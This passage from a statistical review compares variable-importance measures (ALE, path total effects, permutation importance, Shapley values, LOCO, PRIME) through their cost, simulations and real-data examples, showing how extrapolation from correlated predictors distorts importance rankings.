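Wide intervals bring back some extrapolation. In a sample of 1,000 cases, the lowest of ten equal-count intervals for a standard normal predictor runs from about $-3.2$ to $-1.3$. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, a case with both values near $-1.3$ needs a prediction at $x_1 = -3.2$, which is more than four conditional standard deviations from the mean of $X_1$ given that $x_2$. Using more intervals reduces this problem but leaves fewer cases in each. Heiß and colleagues note that the estimated ALE curve converges to its target as the intervals narrow, if the number of cases grows fast enough relative to the number of intervals.

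Estimating the total effect accurately also requires enough paths. In the uniform example, with many intervals and $L$ cases in each, the estimated spread is close to $(L - 1)/(L + 1)$ times its true value, or 82% with ten paths and 98% with a hundred. If an analyst increases $K$ in proportion to $n$, as Zhu and Apley assume when they estimate the computation required, the number of paths does not grow and this bias remains.

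Like the ALE curve, the method needs only $2n$ evaluations of $f$ per predictor, however many intervals there are. The same differences give the main effect and both versions of the total effect. The quantile version then only requires sorting the differences, while the connected version requires building its tree, which takes time proportional to $nd\log(n/K)$ per predictor. Even a linear model with $d$ predictors takes time proportional to $nd$ to make $n$ predictions, so for most models the evaluations of $f$ take most of the time.

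Permutation importance with a single shuffle also takes $2n$ evaluations, half for the original rows and half for the shuffled ones. It usually takes more in practice because analysts average over several shuffles. With 10,000 cases, the path method takes 20,000 evaluations per predictor, and permutation importance with 30 shuffles takes 310,000. A common sampling method for marginal Shapley values uses 200 evaluations per case by default, or two million per predictor.

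Zhu and Apley timed the methods on a laptop, with data sets of 10,000 and 17,333 cases. For each predictor, the main effect and the quantile version took less than a second each, and the connected version took about two to three seconds. Permutation importance with 50 shuffles took between ten seconds and a minute, and Shapley values took 12 to 40 minutes. All three measures were much faster than Shapley values, but they would save little time over permutation importance for an analyst satisfied with one or two shuffles.

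## What happens with fitted models

The proofs that a measure has a property treat $f$ as given. In practice, a learning algorithm produces $f$ from a sample, and most people judge a score by whether it reflects the relationship that generated the data. The score can mislead them because the measure is defined to quantify something other than what they want to know, or because the fitted function is wrong at the points where the measure evaluates it.

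A simulation can show whether an objectionable score comes from the measure's definition or from estimation, because the true function is known. If the score is still objectionable when computed exactly from that function, the definition is at fault; otherwise, the problem was estimation. The positive Shapley effect of a proxy comes from the definition, since it remains positive in exact calculations.

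### Forests and networks outside the data

Earlier studies of random forests had found that permutation importance favors correlated predictors. To explain why, Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that was a linear function of ten predictors plus a little noise. The first five predictors had a coefficient of 1, the sixth 0, and the others 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All were uniform between 0 and 1 and independent, except that $X_1$ and $X_2$ had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9. They trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression on 2,000 cases, then ranked the predictors by permutation importance.

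When the predictors were independent, all three models ranked them in the order of their coefficients. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear regression still did. The forest and the network ranked $X_1$ and $X_2$ above the three other predictors with the same coefficient, and often above the predictor with a coefficient of 1.2.

The definition of permutation importance does not cause the problem, because the measure has additive recovery and the true function is additive. The linear regression confirms this, since it is additive everywhere, including where there are no data.

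More data only partly corrected the rankings. In a second simulation, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $X_1$ and $X_2$ to 0.8 and varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, even modest correlations caused the pair to be ranked above predictors with a coefficient of 1. Larger samples removed this error when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, the pair's average rank (counting from the least important) fell as the sample grew but never went below 5, although the correct rank was 4.

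In their simplest example, the outcome is $X_1$ plus noise, and the absent predictor $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $X_1$. They fit a forest to 200 cases. Near the data, the forest's predictions depend almost entirely on $x_1$, but in the two corners of the predictor space that contain no data, they depend on both predictors.

This happens because a tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same leaf, and a leaf that extends into an empty corner contains only cases from along the diagonal. At the point $(0.9, 0.1)$, for example, a tree that splits on $x_1$ averages cases near $(0.9, 0.9)$ and predicts about 0.9, while a tree that splits on $x_2$ averages cases near $(0.1, 0.1)$ and predicts about 0.1. If the forest has equal numbers of both kinds of tree, it predicts 0.5. Shuffling $x_2$ from 0.9 to 0.1 then changes the prediction from 0.9 to 0.5, so $X_2$ gets a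 positive score.

That score is correct for the forest as a function, since the forest uses $x_2$ in the corners. It is wrong as a description of the outcome, and it is of little use for understanding the forest's predictions for real cases.

### Two nearly identical predictors

Zhu and Apley tested how much this matters when two predictors are almost the same. They drew points along the line $x_1 = x_2$ from 0 to 1 and added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each coordinate, which gives a correlation of 0.97. The outcome was $x_1 + x_2^2$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They generated 100 data sets of 200 cases and trained a neural network on each.

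The two terms have variances of 0.0858 and 0.0922. Zhu and Apley report square roots of scores, so the targets are 0.293 and 0.304. Permutation importance is twice the variance before taking the root, so its targets are 0.414 and 0.429. The table gives the mean of each score over the 100 networks, with the standard deviation in parentheses, and the pair of scores from the network where the two predictors' scores differed most.

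| Score | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Most unequal pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE main effect | 0.288 (0.036) | 0.307 (0.031) | 0.202, 0.379 |
| Path total effect, connected | 0.289 (0.034) | 0.308 (0.031) | 0.202, 0.379 |
| Permutation importance | 0.474 (0.130) | 0.513 (0.187) | 0.201, 0.930 |
| Marginal Shapley | 0.301 (0.067) | 0.328 (0.132) | 0.689, 0.005 |

The mean scores are all fairly close to their targets, although permutation importance is 14% too high for $X_1$ and 19% too high for $X_2$. But relative to their means, the permutation and Shapley scores vary two to four times as much as the ALE scores. An analyst has only one data set, and with bad luck could have gotten Shapley scores of 0.689 and 0.005 for two predictors that matter about equally.

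The network behind those two scores almost certainly used both predictors. If it had ignored $X_2$ near the data, the ALE score of $X_1$ would have been about 0.59, the standard deviation of the output, and the ALE score of $X_2$ would have been near zero. But the two ALE scores differed by at most 0.177 in all 100 networks, so the Shapley score of 0.005 must come from the network's behavior away from the data.

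Checking the networks' accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Their cross-validated $R^2$ was close to 0.972, the highest value possible given the noise. Cross-validation uses held-out cases from the same narrow band, so it can't detect errors outside that band.

The ALE scores are better but far from exact. In the worst network they were 0.202 and 0.379. Their squares differ by a factor of 3.5, while the true variances differ by 7%. Avoiding extrapolation can't eliminate this error, because with 200 cases and a correlation of 0.97 between the two predictors, the data contain limited evidence about how to divide the effect between them.

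### What the ground truth assumes

Zhu and Apley call these targets the "ground truth", in quotation marks, and say that they follow from additive recovery. A measure without this property would miss the targets even with unlimited data. In the simulation with two nearly identical predictors, for example, LOCO's exact scores would be about 0.07 and 0.08 on the same scale. These scores are much lower than the targets, but they correctly describe how little accuracy the best model would lose if only one of the two predictors were removed.

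Zhu and Apley leave conditional measures out of their simulations because they consider them inappropriate as importance measures. The simulations therefore compare measures that mostly share a target, and show which one comes closest to it when the model is imperfect. They provide no evidence that additive recovery is a desirable property. The case for that has to rest on arguments such as the one about an engineer who may later break the correlation.

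The same circularity affects other studies. Hooker and Mentch treat the order of the coefficients as correct when they criticize permutation importance, but the alternatives they recommend depart from that order in the other direction by lowering the scores of correlated predictors. Cho and Joseph measure errors relative to proportional marginal effects (PME), which their own method estimates.

The targets also describe the true function, whereas Zhu and Apley set out to explain fitted networks. Near the data, the networks nearly match the true function, so a measure that evaluates them only there can describe both. A permutation score that relies on predictions away from the data can describe the network accurately and still miss the target.

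### Three accurate models, different rankings

With more data, the scores vary less from sample to sample, but they can still depend on the kind of model. Zhu and Apley generated 10,000 cases with four predictors, each uniform between 0 and 1, from the function

$$4x_1 + 3.87x_2^2 + 2.97\,\frac{e^{-5+10x_3}}{1 + e^{-5+10x_3}} + 13.86\,(x_1 - 0.5)(x_2 - 0.5).$$

$X_2$ and $X_3$ have a correlation of 0.9, $X_1$ and $X_3$ have a correlation of 0.2, and the other pairs are independent. $X_4$ is absent. The coefficients give every term, including the interaction, a variance of $4/3$. The main effects of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ should therefore be equal, but $X_1$ and $X_2$ should have larger total effects than $X_3$.

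A neural network, boosted trees and a random forest all reached a cross-validated $R^2$ of about 0.97, nearly the maximum. The rows for the true function are calculated from the variances of its terms, and the other rows give the reported scores for one typical data set. All values in the table are square roots.

| Score | Function | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path total effect, connected | True function | 1.633 | 1.633 | 1.155 | 0 |
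| | Neural network | 1.633 | 1.633 | 1.140 | 0.021 |
| | Boosted trees | 1.652 | 1.564 | 1.169 | 0.036 |
| | Random forest | 1.685 | 1.648 | 1.237 | 0.041 |
| Permutation importance | True function | 2.309 | 2.309 | 1.633 | 0 |
| | Neural network | 2.306 | 2.322 | 1.578 | 0.031 |
| | Boosted trees | 2.293 | 2.043 | 1.767 | 0.099 |
| | Random forest | 2.292 | 1.865 | 2.007 | 0.154 |
| Marginal Shapley | True function | 1.291 | 1.291 | 1.155 | 0 |
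| | Neural network | 1.311 | 1.336 | 1.130 | 0.014 |
| | Boosted trees | 1.301 | 1.200 | 1.230 | 0.035 |
| | Random forest | 1.276 | 1.049 | 1.370 | 0.017 |

For the neural network, every measure correctly ranks $X_2$ above $X_3$. For the forest, permutation importance and Shapley values both reverse the order, and the Shapley score of $X_3$ is the highest of all. For the boosted trees, only the Shapley scores reverse the order, and they do so narrowly. The path measure gives the correct order for all three models.

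The scores of $X_1$, which is nearly independent of the other predictors, hardly change from one model to another. Only the scores of the strongly correlated pair are wrong, which suggests that extrapolation is the cause. To check this, Zhu and Apley tested the models on new cases with independent predictors. The boosted trees, and especially the forest, were much less accurate on these cases than the network.

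Both correlated predictors scored too high in Hooker and Mentch's simulation. Here one scores too high and the other too low, so an analyst can't correct for extrapolation by lowering the scores of all correlated predictors.

As expected, roughness in the forest's predictions inflates the quantile version of the path measure. It gives $X_3$ a total effect of 1.773, compared with a main effect of 1.218. After squaring, more than half of the total effect would be attributed to interaction, although $X_3$ has no interactions. The connected version gives a total effect of 1.237.

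Two scores designed for trees do worse. The first adds up how much the splits on each predictor reduce the training error. It gives $X_3$ about twice the score of $X_1$ or $X_2$ in the forest, and an even larger lead in the boosted trees. The second is the forest's original permutation score, which tests each tree on the cases left out of its training. It gives $X_1$ more than eight times the score of any other predictor.

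### Do trained models ignore absent predictors?

No measure gives $X_4$ a score of exactly zero. This doesn't violate the zero property, because $X_4$ is absent only from the true function, and a trained model almost always uses every predictor a little. $X_4$ also matters less than the raw scores suggest. Squaring the forest's permutation scores of 0.154 for $X_4$ and 2.007 for $X_3$ gives 0.024 and 4.03, so $X_4$ gets less than 1% as much as $X_3$. But $X_4$ is easy for a model to ignore because it is independent of the other predictors, so a proxy would be a harder test.

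Reyero Lobo and colleagues expect models to learn to ignore even proxies, given enough data. Suppose that $X_j$ adds no information about $Y$ once the other predictors are known, and that the loss is convex, like squared error. Averaging a model's predictions over $X_j$, given the other predictors, then never increases the expected loss. So varying with $X_j$ never improves a model, and training should gradually remove the dependence.

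This argument applies only where there are data. A model can reach almost the lowest possible loss and still depend on $X_j$ in a corner of the predictor space that has no data, as the forest trained on 200 cases did. For permutation importance, Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore have to assume that the dependence also vanishes at the shuffled points, and they test this assumption by experiment.

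They trained a dozen kinds of regression model, and a similar set for classification, on simulated data from eight designs. The designs had between two and 100 predictors, with linear, quadratic and interacting effects. Seven used correlations of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. They also tried an ensemble of all the models and, on the smaller problems, TabICL, a recent deep learning model for tables. Uninformative predictors got negligible permutation scores overall. In some designs with a correlation of 0.9, neural networks and nearest-neighbor models gave them small positive scores, still far below those of the informative predictors.

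In another simulation, Reyero Lobo and colleagues compared twelve ways of computing importance on 5,000 cases with ten correlated predictors, where the outcome was $X_0 + 2X_1 - X_4^2 + X_7X_8$. Three gave clearly positive scores to predictors missing from this formula: conditional SAGE, the value that conditional SAGE assigns to a predictor on its own, and the accuracy of a model trained on that predictor alone. By definition, all three give positive scores to predictors that are merely correlated with those in the formula, so more data would not bring these scores to zero. The other nine gave the missing predictors scores near zero, whether the model was a boosted ensemble, a forest, a neural network or a support vector machine.

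These results suggest that permutation importance can detect uninformative predictors in large samples but is less reliable for ranking the informative ones. In the four-predictor simulation, the forest's importance score for $X_4$ was near zero, but its scores for $X_2$ and $X_3$ were in the wrong order.

Small samples are harder. Cho and Joseph used a standard test function,

$$10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3 - 0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5,$$

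and gave each of the five predictors an absent proxy, correlated with it at about 0.9. With 100 cases and 30 repetitions, the average absolute SHAP values of boosted trees were positive for all five proxies. PRIME, which screens out predictors before dividing the variance, usually gave the proxies exactly zero. Huang and Joseph's method, which computes Shapley effects after screening, often selected the proxies of $X_1$ and $X_2$.

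The positive SHAP scores show that the boosted trees had learned to use the proxies, which happens easily with 100 cases. Cho and Joseph attribute these scores to the Shapley approach, but the version of SHAP they used follows the splits in the trees and gives zero to any predictor that no tree splits on. The scores therefore result from estimation error in the model, whereas the similar scores from conditional SAGE follow from how that measure is defined.

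A good definition does not guarantee a good estimate either. In theory, PME gives an absent proxy a score of zero, but an existing estimator of it varied widely in the same experiment and sometimes returned negative scores. Cho and Joseph compared this estimator with PRIME using half the sum of the absolute errors, which is the share of importance assigned to the wrong predictors when the shares add up to one.

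| Cases | PRIME | PRIME without screening | Existing PME estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.103 | 0.134 | 0.748 |
| 200 | 0.083 | 0.109 | 0.773 |
| 500 | 0.045 | 0.058 | 0.843 |

These are the errors at a correlation of 0.9. Most of the improvement comes from better estimates of the explained variance, since PRIME is nearly as accurate without screening. The existing estimator does not improve with more data.

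### Real data

With real data there is no true function to compare against, so a score can only be checked for plausibility and for agreement with other scores. Zhu and Apley trained a neural network on 17,333 hours of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., to predict the logarithm of the number of rentals from ten predictors. The cross-validated $R^2$ was about 0.93. These are the square roots of the scores for the five predictors with the largest total effects:

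| Predictor | ALE main effect | Path total effect, connected | Permutation importance | Marginal Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour of the day | 1.233 | 1.983 | 1.870 | 1.269 |
| Working day | 0.090 | 0.561 | 0.671 | 0.240 |
| "Feels like" temperature | 0.262 | 0.363 | 0.401 | 0.245 |
| Quarter since the start of 2011 | 0.261 | 0.287 | 0.419 | 0.281 |
| Holiday | 0.025 | 0.268 | 0.287 | 0.058 |

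Working day ranks fifth by main effect but second by total effect. After squaring, its main effect is less than 3% of its total. To find the interaction behind this gap, Zhu and Apley computed ALE effects for working day paired with every other predictor. The strongest was with the hour, as in Herbinger and colleagues' bike example. Working days have morning and evening rush-hour peaks that other days lack.

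Shapley values rank working day fourth, mainly because mean squared Shapley values by definition give interactions less weight than total effects do.

The size of the total effect is less certain than the interaction. Working day is an exact function of two other predictors, day of the week and holiday, so changing it while keeping them fixed always produces an impossible row, such as an ordinary Tuesday that is not a working day. The path measure makes this change for every case, so its score of 0.561 depends entirely on extrapolation, as does the permutation score. LOCO would avoid the impossible rows by refitting without the predictor, but its score would be close to zero because the other two predictors contain the same information.

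The scores also give different results for the hour. Based on the squared path scores, interactions make up 61% of its total effect. Halving the squared permutation score to put it on the same scale, and comparing it with the same main effect, gives 13%. Part of the difference may be because each path for the hour joins many steps taken from different days, so imperfect links can add up. The path measure's gap seems a better guide to whether a predictor interacts than to how much.

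Reyero Lobo and colleagues also used bike rentals and found that every measure satisfying their minimal axiom gave the year a score near zero. They acknowledge that this does not prove the year is irrelevant, so they added an artificial predictor that was irrelevant by construction but had a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the real ones. Permutation importance gave it a score of zero. LOCO's exact value is also zero, but its estimates again varied widely and were often nonzero.

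Cho and Joseph analyzed 1,030 measurements of the strength of concrete, replacing the amount of water with the ratio of water to binder, which engineers already know affects strength. In 100 random subsamples of 824 measurements, PRIME ranked this ratio and the age of the concrete highest, followed by cement. The average absolute SHAP values gave the same top three but were also positive for every other ingredient, which Cho and Joseph consider possibly unrealistic. The existing PME estimator usually gave the ratio a low score.

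PRIME and SHAP agree on the top three ingredients, which is encouraging, but we can't tell from this which is right about the others. A zero from PRIME means that an ingredient did not improve the predictions by more than the margin for sampling error, so an ingredient with a small real effect on strength could easily score zero.
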